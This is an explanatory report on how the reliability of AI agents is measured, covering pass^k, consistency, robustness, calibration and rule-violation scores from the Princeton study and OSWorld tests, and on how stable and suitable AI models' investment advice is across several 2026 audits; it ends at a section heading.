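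A long horizon is also little evidence of how reliably an agent can do work made up of many short tasks. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Similarly, an agent that checks a portfolio on each of about 250 trading days a year is doing one short task 250 times, and the $p^n$ formula applies to the year as a whole. If the checks are independent and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it has an 8% chance of finishing the year without a mistake. At 99.9%, the chance is 78%. Testers call the equivalent measure pass^k when they repeat an identical task. A firm using this agent needs to know how often it fails at a ten-minute job, which a 50% horizon of a working week doesn't measure.

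## How is reliability measured beyond the success rate?

Two agents with the same 70% success rate can need very different handling. Suppose Agent A always solves the same 70% of its tasks and always fails the others, while Agent B has a 70% chance of solving each task. A firm that used Agent A to rebalance portfolios could learn which accounts it gets wrong and give them to a person. The firm couldn't do this with Agent B, because it could get any account wrong on any day.

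### Repeating each task

Testers can tell the two agents apart by running each task several times. They often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all $k$ succeed. If every run of a task has the same independent chance of success $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

and the tester averages each over all the tasks. Outcome consistency measures only how far the runs agree. For each task it equals $(2p-1)^2$, which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

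| Measure | Agent A: always solves the same 70% | Agent B: 70% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 70% | 70% |
| pass@3 | 70% | 97% |
| pass^3 | 70% | 34% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.16 |

pass@k is the useful number when someone can pick out the good attempt. A programmer who gets three versions of a repair can test them all and keep the one that works, so Agent B would be the better choice. An investment agent's trades take effect whether or not they are right, and there pass^k matters more.

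In practice, testers have to estimate these numbers from a limited number of runs. If a task succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs, the usual estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k \approx \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. With 8 successes in 10 runs and $k = 8$, there are 45 possible groups, and only one consists entirely of successes. The estimate is therefore 1/45, or 2.2%. The tempting shortcut is to raise the observed success rate to the eighth power, which gives $0.8^8$, or 17%.

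The shortcut gives too high an estimate on average because raising the observed success rate to the eighth power inflates lucky results more than it shrinks unlucky ones. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, so that its true pass^8 is 17%. In ten runs of a task, it will sometimes succeed nine or ten times and sometimes only six or seven. Averaged over many tasks, the shortcut gives 29%, while the estimate from groups gives the correct 17%. The estimate from groups is a poor guide to any single task, though, since it jumps from 2.2% for eight successes to 20% for nine and 100% for ten.

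The share of tasks an agent completes at least once can be much larger than the share it completes every time. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary work on a desktop computer. The agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks but every time on only about 36%. On about 42% of tasks, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others, so a single run could have shown either result.

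Models much newer than GPT-5 have the same problem, to a lesser degree, on very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses 544 simple prompts in families of four. One task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five of 18 models scored 100% on a version of pass@4 that covers whole families, but averaged 85.8% on the matching version of pass^4. These are single prompts, so the result is weak evidence of how the same models would do as agents.

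### Four dimensions of reliability

An agent that solves more tasks will usually have a higher pass^k, so the measure mixes reliability with ability. It also leaves out how well the agent copes with changed conditions, whether it can tell when it has failed, and how much damage it does. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to address these gaps in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They studied how aviation, nuclear power, car-making and similar industries assess reliability and found four recurring concerns, which they call consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They then defined twelve metrics for AI agents, each running from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

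Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can calculate this probability for agents yet. "Failure" is ambiguous because an agent may reach the right result in an unsafe way, and nobody can list in advance all the requests and web pages an agent will encounter. The researchers describe their metrics as a working substitute for this probability.

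**Consistency** has four metrics, including outcome consistency and two that compare the agent's trajectories in different runs. One of these two compares how often each type of action occurs, and the other compares the order of the actions. Suppose a customer-service agent looks up a customer, reads her orders, reads her payment methods and cancels an order. In another run, it reads the payment methods before the orders. Both runs contain the same mix of actions, so the first trajectory metric is 1. Turning one four-action sequence into the other takes two edits, so the second is $1 - 2/4$, or 0.5. Princeton University's *Methodology* restricts the trajectory comparisons to successful runs, because failed ones may differ for unrelated reasons.

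The fourth metric, resource consistency, measures how steady the agent's costs, running time and number of calls are:

$$C_{\text{res}} = e^{-\overline{CV}}$$

where $\overline{CV}$ is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over the different resources. If they typically vary by 20% of their mean, the score is 0.82.

**Robustness** has three metrics, all with the same form:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{success rate under changed conditions}}{\text{normal success rate}},\ 1\right)$$

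For fault robustness, the testers make some tool calls fail. For environment robustness, they change the format of the data and tools, for example by renaming fields or switching from a 24-hour to a 12-hour clock. For prompt robustness, they reword the instructions without changing their meaning. Because the formula uses overall success rates, an agent would still score 1 if, after the rewording, it failed five tasks it had previously solved and solved five it had previously failed.

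**Predictability** is how well an agent's stated confidence predicts whether it succeeds. Calibration measures how closely that confidence matches the agent's success rate. The tester groups results by similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, averages the gaps weighted by the number of results, and subtracts that average from 1. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence, with ties counting half. An agent whose confidence is unrelated to its success scores 0.5.

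An agent can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination. Suppose it states 90% confidence on ten tasks and solves six, then states 50% on another ten and solves five. The gaps between its confidence and its success rate are 30 points and zero, an average of 15, so its calibration is 0.85. But its discrimination is only 0.55, barely better than chance. Agent B could be perfectly calibrated by stating 70% every time, but its stated confidence wouldn't show a firm which accounts to check.

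The third predictability metric, the Brier score, combines the other two:

$$P_{\text{Brier}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $c_i$ is the stated confidence in result $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. In the example with two levels of confidence, the agent scores 0.71.

**Safety** has a narrow meaning here. A language model reads each trajectory and looks for broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. Compliance, $S_{\text{comp}}$, is the share of results with no violation. The harm score, $S_{\text{harm}}$, covers only the results that do contain one. It is 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation in each, where a low-severity violation counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. Together they give

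$$R_{\text{saf}} = 1 - (1-S_{\text{comp}})(1-S_{\text{harm}})$$

The overall reliability score is the simple average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency is the equally weighted average of outcome, trajectory and resource consistency, and predictability is the Brier score.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average because averaging would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well in 99% of runs and causes the worst grade of harm in the other 1% has a safety score of 0.99. If safety were a fourth equal part of the average, those disasters would lower the agent's overall score by only 0.0025. Even a separate safety score can hide them, since an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of runs also scores 0.99. The two component scores, for how often violations occur and how severe they are, distinguish these agents, so they are more informative than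 the combined score.

### How the Princeton team tested agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 web-research and reasoning questions from GAIA and 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks, leaving out the 24 with known faults. They ran every task five times, with the temperature at zero for the models that allow it. After each run, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Ordinary users of most leading models have no other way to measure confidence, but because the question comes after the run, a warning from an agent that trades alone would come after the order had gone through.

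For the prompt test, GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried customer, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. For the fault test, software intercepted each tool call with probability 0.2 and simulated a fault such as a timeout, server error or rate limit.

The agent may have encountered far fewer faults than that rate suggests. The testing software allowed up to three retries, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first, 50% on the second and 70% on the third, so all three fail about one time in ten. In the published code outline, the software makes these retries itself. If the real code works the same way, the agent would encounter a fault on about 2% of its calls.

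The newest models in the study are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all released between February and May 2026. The study does not cover Claude Opus 4.8 or its successor, Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced in July. It also excludes the strongest models of late 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The results are therefore better evidence of how reliability has related to ability so far than of how reliable the best agents are today.

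### Results by dimension

The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents. The scores come from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an online dashboard that covers both benchmarks. The agents' success rates ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%.

| Dimension | Metric | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.90 |
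| Consistency | Order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Robustness | Prompts | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Safety | Harm | 0.39 | 0.88 |

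(Readers may come across lower outcome-consistency figures of 0.30 to 0.75. Those come from an early version of the formula, which mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results.)

The dashboard also has a separate page for each model on the τ-bench tasks. The next table compares Princeton University's pages for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean).

| Metric | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
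|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Prompt robustness | 1.000 | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Brier score | 0.380 | 0.695 | 0.844 |
| Compliance | 0.359 | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

GPT-5.5 succeeds almost four times as often as Claude 3 Haiku, yet its outcomes are only slightly more consistent. Haiku is consistent because it fails mostly the same tasks every time. Across both benchmarks, agents were more consistent in their mix of actions than in the order of those actions. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to do a task.

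The small differences in consistency deserve little weight. Every τ-bench success rate in this table matches a whole number of successful runs out of 78, which suggests that each of the 26 tasks was run three times, not five as the paper describes. If so, Haiku had mixed results on seven tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and GPT-5.5 on five, and the rise from 0.795 to 0.829 reflects a difference of one task.

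Most agents scored close to 1.00 for robustness to faults and to changes in the environment, but so few faults reached them that the test probably wasn't hard enough to show whether they recover well. They were less robust to reworded instructions, especially on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misread instruction does limited damage in τ-bench because an airline agent has only a few valid actions, whereas on the open web it can lead the agent to an entirely different search. Haiku's perfect score for prompt robustness is weak evidence that it handles rewording well, since it fails four runs in five and its success rate has little room to fall.

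Calibration, or how accurately agents judge how often they succeed overall, has improved a lot in recent models, and Claude models tend to do best. Discrimination, or how well agents spot their own failures, has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models are worse than older ones.

Even GPT-5.5's Brier score of 0.844 is only slightly better than the 0.837 that an agent with the same success rate would get by stating 79.5% confidence after every run. GPT-5.2 would have scored 0.761 by stating its average success rate every time, which is better than the 0.695 it got by judging each run.

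On safety, the newest models break far fewer rules. The most common violation for every model was financial, meaning a wrong charge or refund, according to Princeton University's *Key Findings*. Serious violations were rare, but GPT-5.5 broke at least one rule in about 6% of runs, slightly more than its predecessor, a difference of a single run. An investment agent handles money in much the same way, so the type of error is more worrying than the small change in how often rules were broken.

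### Is reliability really lagging?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years of rapid progress in ability, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The GAIA result is the stronger evidence because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 succeed more often on that benchmark than their predecessors, but researchers at Princeton University found them no more reliable.

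On τ-bench, how far reliability lags behind the success rate depends on how you measure improvement. From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, the success rate rose by 59 points and overall reliability by only 0.19. However, Haiku already had a reliability score of 0.70, partly because it failed so consistently and its success rate was too low to fall much when conditions changed. The lag is smaller when measured as a share of the possible improvement, since GPT-5.5 closed 63% of Haiku's gap to a perfect reliability score and 74% of its gap to a perfect success rate.

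Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, that slower progress isn't necessarily slow. If the trend continued linearly, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 90% to 99% will be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

Later evidence suggests that the problem persists. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *ShellBench* tested 12 models in 53,100 runs. GPT-6 Astra came first, but even the best agents failed nearly four tasks in ten. The test also found continuing inconsistency, and safety failures in 15.7% of attempts. Its tasks are different, so the two sets of scores can't be used to infer a trend.

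### Why computer-use agents give different results

A developer can't tell what to fix just from knowing that an agent is inconsistent. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested three possible causes of inconsistency on OSWorld: randomness, ambiguous instructions, and changes in the agent's plan between runs.

Researchers first removed the randomness from three smaller models by setting the temperature to zero and using calculations that don't vary with server load. This raised pass^3 from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. Also giving each model a fixed plan barely changed the first model's result (18.8%), but it lowered the second's to 16.9% and raised the third's to 21.9%, reversing most of the earlier change in both. Cosmetic changes to the desktop that had nothing to do with the task lowered pass^3 for Claude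 Sonnet 4.6 from 61.2% to 55.7%.

Ambiguous instructions mattered more. The researchers rewrote each instruction to spell out what counts as success. In other tests, they let the agent retry up to five times, either telling it only that it had failed or having a simulated user explain what was wrong. The table gives pass^3 in each case.

| Model | Original instruction | Clearer instruction | Retries, told only of failure | Retries, with an explanation |
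|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45% | 58% | 56% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 67% | 67% | 71% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 36% | 38% | 50% | 63% |

Some of this improvement comes from greater ability rather than greater consistency, because clearer instructions also raised the ordinary success rate. Dividing pass^3 by the success rate gives the chance that, if one run succeeds, two more will too. Clearer instructions raised that chance from 79% to 85% for GPT-5 and from 87% to 92% for Claude. For Kimi it went from 70% to 69%, so Kimi solved more tasks without becoming more consistent.

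Real users would probably see smaller gains, because the clearer wording came from the code that scores the tasks, and the simulated user also had access to the reason the agent had failed. A client who asks an agent to "reduce my risk a bit" has no such code. Retries are also less useful when the failed attempt was a trade.

To test the effect of changing plans, the researchers studied earlier runs of each task, drew up a plan from what had worked, and gave it to the agent for the next runs. With the clearer instructions already in place, two rounds of this raised pass^3 from 57.6% to 65.1% for GPT-5 and from 38.2% to 42.4% for Kimi. Claude's score fell after the first round and almost recovered after the second. The researchers suspect that Claude often solved tasks with code, which made changes that their system for reviewing runs couldn't detect. A plan based on past successes is probably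 worth trying, but a firm would have to check that it helps the model it uses.

### Objections to the Princeton metrics

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own metrics until agents are perfect or nearly so, and that current agents are far from that point. An agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent, so measuring its reliability separately would be redundant. In their post, they put the threshold at a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999% for an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting.

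The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because two of the main metrics depend on the success rate well before it reaches 100%. An agent that succeeds in 99% of runs cannot have an outcome consistency below 0.96, however randomly its failures occur. It could also get a Brier score of 0.99 by stating 99% confidence every time. Both scores would look excellent even if nobody could predict which runs would fail. Discrimination doesn't have this problem, so it would become the more useful metric as agents improve.

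A second objection is that people may want an agent's behavior to vary. A brainstorming tool that always produced the same ideas would be useless, and an agent that can reach a goal by several routes may cope better when one is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest that users leave out trajectory consistency where it doesn't suit the work. An investment firm might well keep it, because a fixed procedure is easier to audit.

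The choice of metrics and weights is also subjective, as the researchers admit. They chose the metrics before running the experiments so that the results couldn't influence the choice, and they advise users to look at the individual metrics that matter for their purpose. On the dashboard, for example, the agent that ranks third of 15 for overall reliability ties for the worst discrimination score, 0.54. It would be a poor choice for a firm that wanted to use the agent's own confidence to decide which cases a person should check.

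Rabanser and colleagues used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and they acknowledge that a different scaffold could produce a different reliability profile. This is a serious limitation, because Bjarnason and colleagues found that switching scaffolds changed one model's success rate by nearly 29 points. Rabanser and colleagues plan to test widely used scaffolds such as Claude Code and Codex.

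The safety scores depend on the judgement of GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is much weaker than many of the agents it assessed. The researchers recognise that the judge may be unreliable and want to add human checks and metrics that need no judge. Code could detect wrong charges and refunds by comparing the amount in the database with the correct one. But a skipped identity check leaves the database unchanged, so a person or a model still has to read the trajectory to detect it.

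## How stable and suitable is the investment advice that AI models give?

Tests of investment advice can measure stability, suitability or outcomes. Advice is stable if it stays the same when nothing relevant about the client has changed. It is suitable if it fits the client. The outcome is what happens to the client's money, which also depends on the markets and on whether the client follows the advice. If an adviser told every client to put 60% of their money in stocks, the advice would be perfectly stable but often unsuitable, and most of the clients would still do well in a good decade for stocks.

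### One client, two answers

Advisers normally ask clients how much risk they are willing to take, but many people give a different answer when asked again. In the US Survey of Consumer Finances, the same households answered this question in 2007 and 2009, choosing from four options that ranged from no financial risk to substantial risk. Among the 3,712 households where the same person replied both times, 41% chose a different answer the second time.

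In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used these replies to audit seven AI models in October 2026. They gave each model the profiles of 800 of the households, listing age, education, income, net worth, financial assets and the answer to the risk question. The model then recommended what percentage of the financial assets to hold in stocks. Each profile had two versions, one with the 2007 answer and one with the 2009 answer. Everything else stayed at its 2007 value, so only the answer could explain a consistent difference in the advice.

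The table gives the average change in the recommended stock share, in percentage points.

| Model | All households | Households whose answer changed | Same prompt twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
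| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash recommends almost exactly the same stock share each time it is given the same client profile, but the share moves by 35 points when the client picks a different answer. Part of the profile is unreliable, which makes the recommended portfolio unreliable too. Testers who only rerun identical prompts, as in reliability tests that use pass^k, would miss this problem. Setting the temperature to zero made no detectable difference to the swings.

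One profile is of a 46-year-old with $37,000 in financial assets who is willing to take "average financial risks". Moving one step along the four risk-tolerance answers typically changes the share of assets a model recommends holding in stocks by 20 to 29 percentage points. For this client, that means moving about $7,200 to $10,500 into or out of stocks.

The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two surveys, so some people had probably changed their minds for good reasons. Bakshi and colleagues therefore repeated the audit with 171 people from a laboratory study in Basel and Berlin. These people had rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between. The advice still changed by 11 to 18 points on average.

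Younger clients get the least stable advice. The average swing was 20 points for people under 40 and 10 points for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models' advice also shifted more when they did. At the highest risk rating, the models recommended about 85% in stocks for clients under 40 but 55% for those aged 60 and over, so an older client's advice has less room to change.

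Things that have nothing to do with the client can also affect a model's choices. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, showed models irrelevant images before they chose between a safe and a risky asset. Positive images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points, while the models' estimates of the chance that the risky asset was good barely changed.

### How much should the answer count?

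A client who has really become more cautious should get a more cautious portfolio, so some movement is right. Bakshi and colleagues estimate how much by using classical test theory, which psychologists developed to separate real differences between people from errors in measuring them. The theory treats a client's answer as their true attitude plus noise. The best estimate of the attitude is then

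$$\hat{t} = m + \lambda(x - m), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\rho - R^2}{1 - R^2}$$

Here $x$ is the client's answer and $m$ is the answer that their age, income and other known facts would predict. The reliability, $\rho$, is the share of the variation in answers that comes from true attitudes. The correlation between the 2007 and 2009 answers puts it at 0.47. $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the known facts predict, which is 0.21. This gives

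$$\lambda = \frac{0.47 - 0.21}{1 - 0.21} \approx 0.33$$

Of every 100 units of variation in the answers, 47 come from true attitudes and 53 from noise. The facts predict 21 of the 47 units of attitude, which leaves 26 units of attitude and 53 of noise. So when an answer differs from what the facts predict, only about a third of the difference (26 of 79 units) is likely to reflect a true attitude.

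If the facts predict answer 2 on the four-step scale but the client chooses 3, the estimate of the client's attitude should rise by a third of a step, to 2.33. A model that moves its advice by 27 points for a full step should therefore move it by only 9 points.

The calculation depends on five assumptions:

- the noise is unrelated to the client's true attitude;
- the noise is also unrelated to the known facts;
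- the model's advice changes in a straight line with the answer and the facts;
- the correlation between the two answers measures reliability, so attitudes didn't really change in between;
- a model that believes an answer is very reliable responds to it as it would to the client's true attitude.

To apply the last assumption, the researchers told the models that almost everyone gives the same answer when asked this question again. Five models reacted to the answer about as strongly as they had without being told this, and the two Claude models reacted somewhat more strongly. So most of the models seem to treat a noisy answer as accurate by default. Under all five assumptions, their advice moves 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should.

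The fourth assumption is doubtful because of the crisis. With the reliability of 0.57 from the six-month study, the excess falls to between 1.8 and 2.4 times. A reliability of 0.8 would be higher than in any retest of a single risk question that the researchers know of. Even at that level, six models move 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as they should, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 is statistically compatible with the benchmark. The models probably overreact, but by how much is far less certain than the swings themselves. The benchmark also can't identify the right portfolio, because each model's own view of how attitude should affect the stock share is taken as given.

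### Steadying the advice

As a simple remedy, Bakshi and colleagues added a line to the prompt warning that about four in ten people choose a different answer when asked again. This cut the average swing by 4.0 to 8.7 points for six models, but by only 1.4 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The models gave more weight to the client's age instead, and moved everyone towards a middling portfolio. Clients who had refused to take any risk got 22% in stocks on average, up from 4%. That may be a sensible correction for clients who ticked the wrong box, but it overrides the wishes of those who meant their answer.

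Extra questions did not help much either. The models also received the Basel and Berlin participants' answers to three questions about how likely they were to invest in a growth fund, a conservative stock and government bonds. The swings fell by 1.5 to 5.4 points, but for most models the differences in advice between clients shrank about as much, making the advice less personal. It also became more cautious, with average stock shares falling by 5.8 to 12.1 points.

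Those questions were about particular products. Several questions that all measured the same attitude might work better, because their errors would partly cancel out. The average of $k$ such questions has reliability

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

which raises 0.47 to 0.73 with three questions. The audit didn't test this.

The best remedy was to ask the client what had happened. For 200 of the households, the models saw a previous answer and a new one that was one step away. A scripted adviser then asked whether the change was deliberate. In one version, the client had misunderstood the question and wanted to keep the old answer. In the other, the client had changed their mind. The table shows averages across the seven models.

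| What the model had to go on | Movement after a mistaken answer | Movement after a real change |
|---|---|---|
| The new answer alone | 33.5 points | 33.2 points |
| The new answer and the warning | 17.8 points | 17.5 points |
| The client's reply to the question | 1.9 points | 36.8 points |

(The first row is much higher than the 10 to 16 points in the main audit because every household's answer changed here.)

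The warning halved the model's response to both mistakes and real changes, because it gave the model no way to tell them apart. The question removed nearly all of the response to mistakes without reducing the response to real changes. A single prompt containing the same question and reply worked almost as well, so the benefit came from the information rather than the conversation. Real clients will often be less clear than the script, and some won't know why their answer changed. A firm would also have to keep the old answer to notice that it had changed.

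### Advice that depends on one attribute

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested whether models use the rest of a client's circumstances. They invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings, debts, dependants, risk tolerance and investment timeline varied independently. Four OpenAI models (GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4) divided each client's money among 20 products, including stock funds, bonds, savings accounts and cryptocurrency.

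Ross and Lo then trained a simpler statistical model to predict each AI model's choices from the client's details, and measured how much each detail contributed to the predictions. Stated risk tolerance accounted for 88% of the weight in predicting the share GPT-4o put in stocks, compared with 69% for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54% for GPT-5.4 Mini and 55% for the full GPT-5.4. Income contributed very little.

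When the models had to search the web first, the weight on risk tolerance fell for three of them but rose to 63% for GPT-5.4 Mini. The searches made portfolios more diversified, but all three versions of GPT-5.4 gave different clients more similar portfolios, perhaps because they kept finding the same current products.

Ross and Lo report that an earlier study of 32 models found the same heavy reliance on one attribute and considered it broadly appropriate. The textbook formula for the share of a portfolio to hold in stocks supports that view, since risk aversion is its only input that differs between clients. But suitability rules also cover the client's ability to bear risk, which depends on savings, the investment timeline and the need for ready money.

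The exact percentages deserve some caution because they partly reflect how much each attribute varied among the invented clients, who were spread evenly from "conservative" to "aggressive". Nobody knows the correct weight, so 55% is not in itself a sign of bad advice, though GPT-4o's 88% is harder to defend. The reliance was also not total, since GPT-5.4 based its cash recommendations mainly on how much ready money the client already had.

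A model's explanation may make its investment advice seem more tailored than it is. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* compares leading models' answers to the same portfolio question in 21 countries, asked in each country's own language. The explanations referred to local circumstances, but the portfolios were nearly the same everywhere and depended more on the model than on the country. The models also did not account for the household's other assets and debts, even when the question included them.

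### Advice over a lifetime

To study where years of AI advice would lead, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked about 1,000 US adults to describe their finances to an AI model in their own words and request advice on spending and investing. They then simulated 1,000 lives from age 22, with changing pay, job losses and uncertain market returns. Each year, every simulated person sent GPT-5.2 a prompt written by a real person of similar age, income and employment status, with the figures updated. A second model converted the advice into amounts of money, and the simulated person followed it exactly.

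On the basics, the advice was better than what people were doing. A third of survey respondents owned no stocks, and more than a fifth of every age group had less than $10,000 in financial assets. In the simulation, where people followed GPT-5.2's advice, nearly everyone came to own diversified stock funds and had saved more than $10,000 by age 30. The recommended stock share averaged about 65% and declined after age 45, as standard theory suggests it should.

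The advice was worse at adapting to events. When simulated people lost their jobs and about half their income, the model had them cut their spending by about as much, even though many had savings for this situation. In retirement, over 98% of recommended withdrawals were at or below 4% of savings, a popular rule of thumb that leaves many people spending less than they could afford.

The model's advice also rarely included rebalancing, which conventional robo-advisers do automatically. It generally covered only new savings, not existing holdings. A detailed prompt from the researchers improved the advice on job loss and retirement but not on rebalancing. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra showed similar patterns.

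Some differences in the advice clients received had no obvious justification. The researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender. The female label lowered the recommended share in diversified stocks by 0.54 points. Prompts written by women lowered it by another 0.96 points, regardless of the label, because women and men asked about different things.

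Choukhmane and colleagues, who used ordinary prompts, also found less repeatable advice than Bakshi and colleagues did. When they sent the same prompt five times, the recommended stock share typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, which implies a gap of about seven points between two answers. Only a small part of this variation came from converting the text answers into numbers. Bakshi and colleagues required the models to reply with a single number, which may have made them look steadier than they would in a normal chat.

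### Human advisers and robo-advisers

Human advisers are not especially good at tailoring advice. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) studied more than 10,000 Canadian advisers and their 800,000 clients. Client characteristics, including age, income and risk tolerance, explained only 13% of the variation in the share clients held in stocks. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 32%. Moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th changed a client's stock share by 20 percentage points, about as much as many of the swings in AI advice.

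The adviser's identity still mattered when the researchers followed clients who switched advisers, which suggests that the pattern was not just a result of similar clients choosing similar advisers. The adviser's own portfolio was the best predictor of the client's. *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* (2024), by Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues, found the same influence in an experiment with 424 German professionals, who had nothing to sell. The professionals adjusted their advice sensibly to the client, but those who took more risk with their own money also recommended more risk to others.

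According to Bakshi and colleagues, a later study by the same team found that an AI model's advice was about three times as sensitive to stated risk tolerance as human advice. Random error in a client's answer therefore probably affects human advice less, but partly because human advisers give the answer less weight. Nobody has run the same retest on human advisers, so their stability can't yet be compared directly with that of AI models.

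Rule-based robo-advisers can have the same weakness as the AI models. A client who scores 16 on one questionnaire and 17 on the next may cross a cut-off and get a different portfolio, even though the software has worked perfectly. Using several questions should help if they measure the same attitude. *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) cites evidence that robo-advisers improve diversification and reduce some investor biases, but also make portfolios more alike. An AI adviser can discuss a wider range of circumstances, but it doesn't necessarily produce a more personal portfolio.

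Baeckström and Matkovskyy also compared AI models with 190 professionals. Each professional and model assessed the same ten fictional wealthy clients and chose one of seven portfolios for each client. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that in the final version, which covered nine models, most AI configurations chose safer portfolios than the professionals and responded less to differences between clients. However, some newer models took more risk, and one configuration of GPT-5.2 came close to the professionals' pattern of choices.

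Under the most cautious configuration's advice, £100,000 would grow to an estimated £189,100 over 20 years, compared with £230,700 under the average human recommendation. A typical adviser's fee of 1% a year would cut the human figure to £190,300, almost eliminating the difference. These projections use assumed returns and depend on markets rewarding the extra risk. They are also a poor guide to suitability, since the riskier portfolio could be wrong for a particular client even if it earned more on average.

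### From advice to outcomes

Of these studies, only Foerster and colleagues observed how real clients' investments performed, and their advisers were human. They estimate that advisers led clients to hold 30 percentage points more in risky assets, which would raise expected returns by about 1.8% a year. The clients paid about 1.7% a year more in fees than they would have for a fund that adjusts its risk with the investor's age, so they kept almost none of the gain.

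The evidence on AI mostly concerns the advice itself, before investors act on it. Bakshi and colleagues measured its stability. Ross and Lo measured whether models use the information needed for suitable advice, though using it doesn't guarantee that the advice is suitable. Choukhmane and colleagues compared the advice with economic theory and simulated its results, assuming that people follow it exactly, which real people may not do. They also cite early data from one AI-powered service whose users did act on its recommendations, but those who intervened more had worse returns for the risk they took.

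The audits by Bakshi, Ross and Choukhmane also tested models that only give advice. Ross and Lo let their models search the web, but none could place an order. If the 46-year-old with $37,000 had an agent that traded on each new answer, ticking the neighbouring box could trigger an order for $7,200 to $10,500. Correcting the mistake would take a second order, and the first might already have created a tax bill. The clarifying question would prevent this only if the agent asked it before trading.

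## How far can tests before deployment predict failures in use?

A test can predict failures in use if it has enough runs to reveal them and those runs resemble real use. Calculating how many runs are enough is easy, but finding out whether they resemble real use is much harder. Few researchers have compared predicted failures with those that occurred after release.

### What a clean record shows

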